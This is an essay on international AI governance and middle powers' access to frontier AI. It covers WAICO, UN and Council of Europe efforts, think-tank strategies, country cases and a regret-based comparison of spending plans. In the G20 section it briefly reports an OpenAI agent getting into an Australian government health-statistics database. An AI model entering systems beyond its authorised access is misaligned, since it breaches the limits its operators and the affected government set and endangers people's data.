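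A health ministry could use these collections to find a tool that has worked in another country's clinics, or a test to run before buying a model. The collections would not give the ministry chips, a model or any right to continued service. The United States endorsed the declaration in February, and in June it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners without breaking any obligation under the declaration.

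Guterres also welcomed a new network for UN members to share experience in building AI skills. Such exchanges cost little, and a country that has trained hospital staff to use AI can help another avoid some mistakes.

### China's cooperation organisation

China proposed a world AI organisation on 26 July 2025 (CGTN, 2026). At the same time, it published a Global AI Governance Action Plan, a statement of intent that encourages countries to build computing infrastructure, share open-source technology and help poorer countries develop skills. It added a second statement of intent in September 2025, an "AI+" cooperation initiative covering five areas that range from people's well-being to culture (World Internet Conference, 2026).

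Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Serbia, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries among the signatories. Kazakhstan, which also belongs to Pax Silica, was one of the 29. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

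The WAICO agreement covers only civilian AI, according to an article-by-article analysis by the legal scholar Konstantinos Magliveras (2026). WAICO is supposed to match suppliers with buyers, train people, coordinate technical standards and encourage joint open-source work. None of the functions Magliveras lists obliges China to supply a model or a chip. Members will pay contributions on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, and companies may also contribute if the organisation's council approves.

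The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. China's legislature approved it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). China was the first country to ratify, according to its foreign ministry in Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). As far as is publicly known, the other two ratifications had not followed by early December.

Magliveras worries about such a low threshold. The council needs two thirds of the members for a quorum, and if consensus fails, two thirds of those voting can decide. With three members, two could run the organisation. With all 38, 26 countries would form a quorum, and 18 votes could decide.

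President Xi made more specific promises in Shanghai, listed in *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Over five years, China will offer developing countries 5,000 training and seminar places and help 30 countries use an AI system for weather warnings. It will also work with six groups of countries, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), to develop centres for applying AI. If 130 countries shared the training places equally, each could send about eight people a year. The weather system may well do more good than the training, because early flood warnings also help people who don't use AI themselves.

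Specialists are divided on how much this will achieve. In DigiChina's *Forum*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes WAICO as a way to get developing countries to use Chinese AI. She thinks the offer is more attractive than China's earlier attempts to found such bodies, but she will not be convinced until a broader range of countries joins. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, thinks the offer will appeal to countries that fear exclusion from the AI economy. She doubts that Beijing would put its promises of equality above its own political preferences, citing Taiwan's efforts to build a model that does not rely on Chinese data.

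The most useful AI that China gives other countries is the downloadable weights of models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which do not come from any of these agreements. Chinese companies decide whether to publish weights, so a WAICO member would have no better claim to the next model than any other country.

### Pooling resources within a region

Neighbouring countries could reduce their dependence on both powers by buying computing capacity together. African governments made the most ambitious proposal at a summit in Kigali in April 2025: a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, twenty times the UN's target, drawing on public, private and charitable money. There is little public evidence that contributors have paid in anything close to $60 billion.

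Latin American countries have pooled data and expertise to build Latam-GPT, a model for the region. Chile's national AI centre led the work, with contributions from institutions in more than a dozen countries, and presented the model in February 2026. The developers adapted one of Meta's Llama models, so the project depends on foreign weights, as Singapore's SEA-LION does. SEA-LION serves the languages of several Southeast Asian countries, but one government pays for most of it.

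Europe's EuroHPC programme shows that sharing supercomputers can work. It buys them jointly and gives researchers and companies in the participating countries time on them. But its members had money, reliable power and decades of practice in running joint institutions.

Other regions also face US chip licensing. The builders of a shared cluster in Brazil or Indonesia, for example, might need the US government's permission to buy the best chips.

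### Who writes the rules

Every country formally has the same standing at the UN, and the Dialogue's co-chairs have so far included El Salvador and Saint Kitts and Nevis. Other negotiations have involved far fewer countries. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI in 2024. Its members negotiated the text with the EU and eleven other states.

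Five of the eleven were Latin American: Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay. The rest were Australia, Canada, the Holy See, Israel, Japan and the United States. Schwab and colleagues point out that no country from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia took part. Cameroon and Ghana joined the responsible committee as observers in 2025, after the text was final.

The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not deal with access to models. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe members. The EU ratified it in May 2026, but the Dutch government's Treaty Database gives no date for its entry into force in the EU.

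Chinasa Okolo and Mubarak Raji documented in 2026 how international AI governance sidelines the priorities of the global majority (most of Africa, Asia and Latin America). They think national and regional strategies are the most practical way to counter this. The Council of Europe's list of negotiators supports their complaint. Such strategies are sensible for rules on hospitals or data, which a country can adopt alone, but an African AI strategy cannot by itself change what Anthropic or the US Commerce Department does.

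Magliveras describes WAICO as a project that one state devised and has so far carried out, though it may look fairer because most of its members are developing countries. Countries that join can vote on its budget and standards, but they had little part in choosing its purposes.

### What poorer countries have asked for

Governments of low- and middle-income countries have mostly asked for the means to develop and govern AI themselves. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on building AI capacity, proposed by China and co-sponsored by more than 140 countries. It calls for help with skills and infrastructure and for an open, fair and non-discriminatory business environment. A year later the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India, South Africa, Ethiopia and Indonesia, issued a statement calling for the UN to be at the centre of AI governance and stressing each country's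 right to make its own rules.

At the General Assembly in September 2026, 128 of 194 speakers mentioned AI, compared with five in 2022. Control, accountability and equitable access were common themes. The co-chairs of the Geneva Dialogue reported broad agreement that countries need capacity, "not access alone".

These requests fit the UN panel's advice, and most of them could be met without giving anybody a dangerous model. But few of these texts include a request for frontier states to give notice before cutting off access, and a country that has trained its engineers can still lose access to its best model overnight. Giving notice would cost a frontier state much less than $3 billion, so developing countries could reasonably add this request to their list for New York.

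### Britain's plan for the G20

Butcher reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN he would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek common international safety standards. The G20 includes both frontier states, as well as India, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and the African Union. That makes it a better place to discuss access than the G7, whose leaders did not adopt the "trusted partners" scheme, but most low-income countries would still not have a seat of their own.

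The G20 works by consensus, so the United States could block any text. President Trump thinks American developers should largely regulate themselves, and he presided over the signing of a voluntary accord among them in Washington. Britain might win agreement more easily on common methods for testing models than on common limits on them, since several national institutes already use its software. But even a successful standard would cover safety, and Burnham does not appear to have linked it to access.

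In a 2026 Chatham House paper, which Schwab and colleagues summarise, Wilkinson and colleagues are pessimistic about this kind of coordination. They argue that private companies hold the information about what models can do, rivalry prevents binding promises, and international institutions cannot enforce anything. They expect real coordination only after an AI crisis that crosses borders, and then only where governments can build on existing institutions.

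Events in 2026 were a limited test of this. Two months after the Hugging Face hack, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. The Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of frontier AI, and the United States and China reached a narrow deal on AI incidents, while other countries got a briefing. Either the incidents were too small to be the crisis Wilkinson and colleagues have in mind, or a crisis will lead mainly to cooperation between the two frontier states.

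### Which of the five concerns these agreements meet

None of the agreements described here protects a country from being cut off from AI. WAICO will require a year's notice from a member that wants to leave, but a member could stop supplying AI without leaving. The agreements also don't limit what developers charge or how they ration their models. The UN fund could pay for some computing power if donors contributed.

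The Dialogue gives every government a chance to object in public to how models are designed. Developers attend but have no duty to respond. Tests in neglected languages may have more effect, because a published result showing that a model is unsafe in Hausa would embarrass its developer and warn hospitals in Nigeria.

Governments have made the most progress in addressing harms from models they cannot inspect. The UN panel gives all governments the same evidence. The EU AI Act goes much further, and it is also an agreement among governments, 27 countries that have no frontier developer of their own. But the European Commission enforces it only on behalf of EU members.

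Governments have made the least progress on sharing the gains from AI. Wiaterek and Snoeij compare AI with outer space. The UN said countries should explore space for the benefit of all humankind, but most poorer countries have fallen behind in using space technology for their economies. No government has agreed to share its tax revenue from AI companies with other countries. The Gates Foundation has publicly promised more money for AI in poor countries than all governments combined have promised to the UN fund.

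## Which mix of regulation, access and building suits which country?

No international agreement yet guarantees a country's access to AI, so each government has to decide how to divide its money, staff and goodwill between regulating, securing access and building. Three think tanks published general advice in 2026. The Tony Blair Institute puts deployment first, Chatham House offers a choice of four approaches, and the Carnegie Endowment thinks the right choice depends on how the technology develops.

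### Carnegie's four scenarios

Winter-Levy and two colleagues at Carnegie describe four scenarios, which differ in the speed of frontier progress and the size of the frontier premium.

In the Chokepoint World scenario, progress is fast and the premium is large. One company or a small group develops systems that others cannot easily copy, partly because it has learned to stop rivals from training on its models' answers. The United States keeps its lead in chips, and its security agencies push to limit who can use models with hacking and military abilities far beyond those of Mythos. Allied governments might get some access for their own agencies, but the public would not.

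The names of the other three scenarios suggest which combinations they represent. The table's priorities for those three are inferences from the framework's logic.

| Scenario | Progress | Frontier premium | Sensible priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Put cheap models to use sooner than competitors do |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Reorganise companies and public services quickly, since every competitor can get similar models |
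| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Negotiate a place in the upper tier while there is time |
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Hold something that the frontier state needs |

Winter-Levy and colleagues accept that the two variables are linked, because progress that depends on huge amounts of compute would probably be fast and favour the leading country. They add that the world may move from one scenario to another. Different users may also face different scenarios at the same time. Open models are good enough for most office work today, so a ministry that drafts letters is already close to Transform or Die, while the people who defend a power grid briefly experienced something like Chokepoint World in June.

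The Carnegie team finds leverage in the supply chain useful in almost every future, and most useful in those that threaten middle powers most. This makes sense because a country that supplies an essential part can ask for continued access in Chokepoint World or a better tier in Tiered Access, and if the premium is small, it still earns money from a growing industry. The main exception would be a future in which developers need far fewer chips, because many of today's essential parts would matter less.

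However, a country can't acquire this kind of leverage quickly. Winter-Levy and colleagues cite Taiwan, which invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s. Its chipmaker TSMC began operating in 1987, but the whole AI industry came to depend on it only decades later. The advice is therefore most useful to countries that already have a strong position and could lose it. For others, the team's more modest suggestions are more practical: keep options open, gather information and insure against the worst futures.

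### Chatham House's four approaches

Chatham House starts from what a country already has and how much dependence it will tolerate. It takes no position on which future is most likely.

| Approach | What the country does | Whom it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialise | Dominates one part of the supply chain, as the Netherlands does with lithography machines | Countries with an existing industrial strength | Nobody knows which parts will be essential in the 2030s |
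| Align | Commits to one superpower in return for access, as the United Arab Emirates has done | Countries with serious security threats or few engineers | The superpower may change its priorities |
| Share | Pools money, rules and purchasing with other countries, as the EU does | Countries that trust one another and face the same threat | Members have to agree and then keep to the agreement |
| Hedge | Combines suppliers from several countries with some domestic capacity, as Japan does | Rich countries with deep technical expertise | Every supplier's government may become suspicious |

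A country that specialises also has to keep what it has built. Chatham House regards Google's 2014 purchase of the London laboratory DeepMind, for around $500 million, as a major strategic loss for Britain. It recommends laws that let governments block such sales.

Chatham House advises countries that align to practise "informed dependence". This means agreeing in writing what each side owes the other and when either may suspend the arrangement. It also means keeping enough engineers to judge the foreign systems and to make leaving possible if the terms get worse. This advice, which dates from February, has limits. The Emirates had negotiated their alignment with the United States carefully, but the June order still covered their citizens.

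Shared projects have a mixed record. Brookings contrasts Airbus with Gaia-X, a European attempt to create shared cloud and data infrastructure. Airbus had its own balance sheet, a duty to deliver aircraft and customers with binding orders. Gaia-X had a standards association, little capital and no single organisation responsible for a product. It never produced a European rival to the large American cloud companies.

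### The case for deployment first

Song and colleagues at the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, argue that a country gains from AI mainly by using it. A hospital, for example, benefits from a working application no matter who trained the model behind it. They think a country that avoids the best systems to stay independent will become poorer and less secure, and therefore more dependent on countries that use those systems.

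One proposal divides AI into seven layers: compute, energy, data, models, applications, skills and governance. For each layer, a government chooses whether to control it, steer it through rules and purchasing, or depend on others. The proposal does not recommend buying everything abroad. It also distinguishes "maker" dependence, in which a country negotiates joint development or technology transfer, from "taker" dependence, in which it accepts a finished system that it can neither change nor check.

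For most governments, this would mean paying for domestic inference but not for frontier training. Song and colleagues suggest that governments publish forecasts of the computing power their country will need in one, three and five years, and say how much of it must be under domestic control. Suppliers would then have a reason to invest, and neighbouring countries could combine their demand to negotiate better terms.

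*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) similarly argues that middle powers can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Forethought, a research group, points out that most of the other inputs AI needs to produce economic value are outside the United States. Much of the gain could therefore arise in other countries, provided they keep their access to frontier AI.

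### Where the advice conflicts

All three think tanks advise against trying to control everything from chips to applications. They differ mainly in how far they trust foreign supply. Song and colleagues assume that a government can secure fairly reliable access through long agreements with developers, with clauses against interruption. Chatham House considers some dependence unavoidable and asks how to manage it. Winter-Levy and colleagues, who wrote after the June cut-off, think the United States may deliberately ration access.

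The cut-off weakened the Tony Blair Institute's assumption, because a clause against interruption binds a developer but not its government. However, it did not refute the case for deployment. If the premium stays small, a country that deploys AI widely can switch most of its work to open models during a cut-off. It will already have trained staff and reorganised their work, which is the hard part.

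Forethought expects wide use to protect a country, because the developer would lose more revenue by cutting it off. This argument is good for developers but weaker for governments, which may order a cutoff despite the developer's losses. In June, Anthropic lost all its sales of two models because of a Commerce Department order, which the department did not withdraw for eighteen days.

The sources also disagree about what countries should use their leverage for. Leicht's *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers* advises each country to find a sector that AI advances need in order to have real-world effects, and to build its economic and foreign policy around that sector. Carnegie gives similar advice. Brookings worries that using such positions as threats would provoke the United States.

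Brookings also suggests using public purchasing to combine deployment with building. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, works and services a year, while public funding for the EU's planned AI "gigafactories" is at most €10 billion. If those authorities committed even 1 per cent of one year's purchases to AI systems for hospitals, railways and power grids, they would create a market worth €20 billion, twice the maximum gigafactory funding. Brookings wants Europe, Japan and South Korea to open such purchasing to one another's companies. The risk, which Leicht also sees in national champions, is that public employees end up with worse products. Brookings reduces this risk by concentrating on systems where legal control and security matter more than having the most capable model, and by letting suppliers build on foreign open models.

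### South Korea: a rich economy with a scarce input

South Korea is strong in memory chips, so specialising in them is an obvious choice, but it can also hedge by developing its own AI models. Brookings reports that Korean developers produced eight of the models that Epoch AI considered notable in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China.

Seoul should use its position in memory chips to seek a notice period before any cut-off and published criteria for becoming a trusted partner, neither of which any ally had in June. It should ask together with Japan and the Netherlands, during negotiations over new factories or supply contracts. Openly threatening to stop memory exports would be reckless for a country that relies on American troops.

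At home, it should protect its lead in memory chips, keep enough inference capacity for essential services, and develop AI for its shipyards, car plants and electronics factories, where its companies have data that foreign developers lack. It could also give itself a power the EU has, to designate models as dangerous even if they fall below the compute threshold.

South Korea should not try to become fully independent in AI. Chatham House reports that the country announced a $75 billion investment in sovereign AI in June 2025, and that the lead strategist wanted "full-stack" sovereignty, with no critical part under foreign control. But $75 billion is only 15 per cent of what Leicht thinks a coalition would need for a frontier project. Most of the money would do more good in chips, electricity and industrial uses.

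The advice would change if memory chips stopped being scarce, for example because the American producer Micron greatly increased production. South Korea would then have less to bargain with and a greater need for a fallback. If Korean companies started choosing domestic models without subsidies or pressure, the government would have a good reason to spend more on them.

### The United Arab Emirates: a small state with capital and energy

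The Emirates have few people but plenty of money and cheap electricity. Chatham House mentions a commitment to invest $200 billion in AI infrastructure. It also thinks energy could become the main limit on AI by 2030 and may give middle powers more leverage than any other resource. It has in mind both the Gulf states and cool countries such as Canada, Sweden and Finland, where data centres need less power for cooling.

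The Emirates can reasonably align with the United States, because nobody else can supply enough advanced chips. But it matters what they get in return for hosting data centres. Forethought suggests that countries build secure data centres for frontier developers in exchange for guaranteed access to the best models. It thinks developers would welcome this, because computers abroad would strengthen their position against pressure from their own government. For the same reason, the US government may insist on conditions that keep it in control.

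The Emirates should therefore also insist on reserved capacity that can run any company's models. If an order blocked an American model, hospitals in Abu Dhabi could run an open one on the same chips. They would need engineers who can make the switch, but hiring them would be easier than acquiring a frontier laboratory.

Forethought also recommends investing in frontier companies once they go public. Shares would give the Emirates part of the profits even if most of the value went to developers. This would address the fifth concern, getting only a small part of the gains, but not the risk of being cut off, because a small shareholder cannot make a company supply a model.

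The UAE government should regulate what it has to guarantee to its partners, especially the security of chips, and how its banks and ministries use AI. It has little to gain from telling developers how to build their models. It can keep adapting Arabic models, but it has no strong case for training another general model from scratch unless that model would clearly beat the free ones. It should rethink this approach if the United States delays chip licences despite the UAE's cooperation, or if Emirati users lose access to computing capacity in their own country during the next restriction. New power plants in the United States would also make the UAE's electricity less valuable to developers.

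### Brazil: a large middle-income country

Brazil has a big market, clean electricity and capable regulators, but it imports its chips and most of its cloud services. Song and colleagues put the country's public AI plan for 2024 to 2028 at about $4 billion. Microsoft and Amazon Web Services have together committed $4.5 billion there, on terms that include reinvestment and compliance with local rules.

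Brazil is large enough to impose some conditions on foreign AI suppliers but too dependent on them to impose many, so it should hedge. It can approve data centres only if they reserve computing capacity for public services, buy closed models from at least two suppliers, and run open models for work that cannot be interrupted. A joint AI laboratory with China also helps it hedge, provided that Brazilian researchers learn skills they can use elsewhere.

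The new American chip licences make hedging harder for Brazil, because the easiest way to get more computing power in the country is now to let an exempt American company own it. Brazil can reduce this problem by using smaller models that need fewer chips and by ordering its own chips well before it needs them.

Brazil's regulators should concentrate on banks, health services, elections and public agencies, where they have real authority. They could ask foreign developers for the documents and test results already prepared for the EU. Brazil should not train a frontier model or promise either superpower that it will stay out of the other's organisations. It has already signed the agreement to found China's cooperation organisation.

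The US government's first decisions on chip licences for Brazil will be important evidence of how much computing capacity the country should build at home. If the US grants them routinely, Brazil can build more. If Chinese developers also stop releasing good open models, the ones Brazil keeps as a fallback will soon be outdated, and a regional model project with its neighbours will look more worthwhile than it does now.

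### Malawi: a low-income country with unreliable power

Most strategies for middle powers barely cover countries like Malawi, where most homes have no electricity. The most similar country that Song and colleagues study is Kenya, which is considerably richer. They describe Kenya's plan as getting access first, then building skills, then seeking influence. Its best-known project, a data centre planned by Microsoft and G42, would run on geothermal power, which Malawi cannot supply on that scale.

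Malawi can still follow the sequence with much cheaper equipment. A laptop running a small open model might use 60 watts, or about half a kilowatt-hour in an eight-hour day. A 200-watt solar panel and a battery could supply that on most days. A rural clinic could use the model to look up treatment guidelines during a power cut, and no foreign government could switch the model off. It would be much weaker than Claude or GPT-6, so nurses would need clear rules on when not to rely on it.

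Malawi should seek cheap API access for work that needs a stronger model, preferably by buying it jointly with its neighbours. A donor can reasonably pay for this, as long as essential services can continue if the donor stops paying. The country should spend its own money mainly on electricity, internet connections and training, which are useful whatever happens to AI.

Malawi's main language, Chichewa, is also spoken in Zambia and Mozambique. The three countries could share the cost of collecting Chichewa text and speech, and test whether foreign models give safe medical advice in the language. These tests, together with basic rules on patients' data and on AI in public services, are the most useful form of regulation available to Malawi. Writing a law for frontier developers would waste the time of its few specialists, and the country does not need a national model or a large data centre.

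A trial in a few dozen clinics should come before any national programme. If patients do no better where nurses use the small model, the money should go to nurses or medicines. If they do much better with the API, reliable connections and protection against losing the service become more urgent.

### Three spending plans and their regrets

A government that cannot predict which scenario will happen can still compare how badly each plan could turn out. Suppose a middle power has €3 billion to spend over five years and considers these plans:

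- Deployment: 90 per cent goes on using foreign AI widely and 10 per cent on testing and regulation.
- Fallback: 60 per cent goes on using foreign AI, 30 per cent on domestic inference and open models, and 10 per cent on testing and regulation.
- National model: 20 per cent goes on using foreign AI, 70 per cent on training a domestic model, and 10 per cent on testing and regulation.

The table shows each plan's net gain in billions of euros, using invented numbers. In the Chokepoint World scenario, the country loses access to foreign models for a year and developers have stopped publishing good open models, so a domestic model is worth more there.

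| Plan | Adopt for Advantage | Transform or Die | Tiered Access | Chokepoint World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | 10 | 16 | 6 | −4 |
| Fallback | 8 | 13 | 8 | 4 |
| National model | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

A plan's regret is how far its result falls short of the best plan's result in the same scenario. In Chokepoint World, for example, the best result is 6 and deployment yields −4, so deployment's regret is 10.

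| Plan | Adopt for Advantage | Transform or Die | Tiered Access | Chokepoint World | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Fallback | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| National model | 6 | 11 | 3 | 0 | 11 |

A government that wants to minimize its largest possible regret would choose the fallback plan, even though that plan is best in only one scenario. This method ignores probabilities, so a very unlikely disaster counts as much as a likely one. A government with some idea of the odds can do better by taking them into account.

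Let p be the chance of Chokepoint World, with its year-long cut-off, and suppose the other three scenarios are equally likely. The expected gains are then

deployment: 10.67 − 14.67p

fallback: 9.67 − 5.67p

national model: 4.67 + 1.33p

Deployment is best when p is below about 11 per cent, the fallback plan when p is between 11 and 71 per cent, and the national model when p is higher. A government that put the chance at 5 per cent before June 2026 and at 25 per cent afterwards should therefore have moved money from deployment to a fallback, but not to a national model.

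If a cut-off lasted only a few weeks, deployment might still yield a gain of 2 in Chokepoint World instead of a loss of 4, and the fallback plan would be better only if p were above 33 per cent. A country whose hospitals and banks already rely on frontier models should expect larger losses from a cut-off, so a fallback is worthwhile at a lower p. Malawi has hardly any services that rely on these models yet, so it can wait longer before paying for a fallback.
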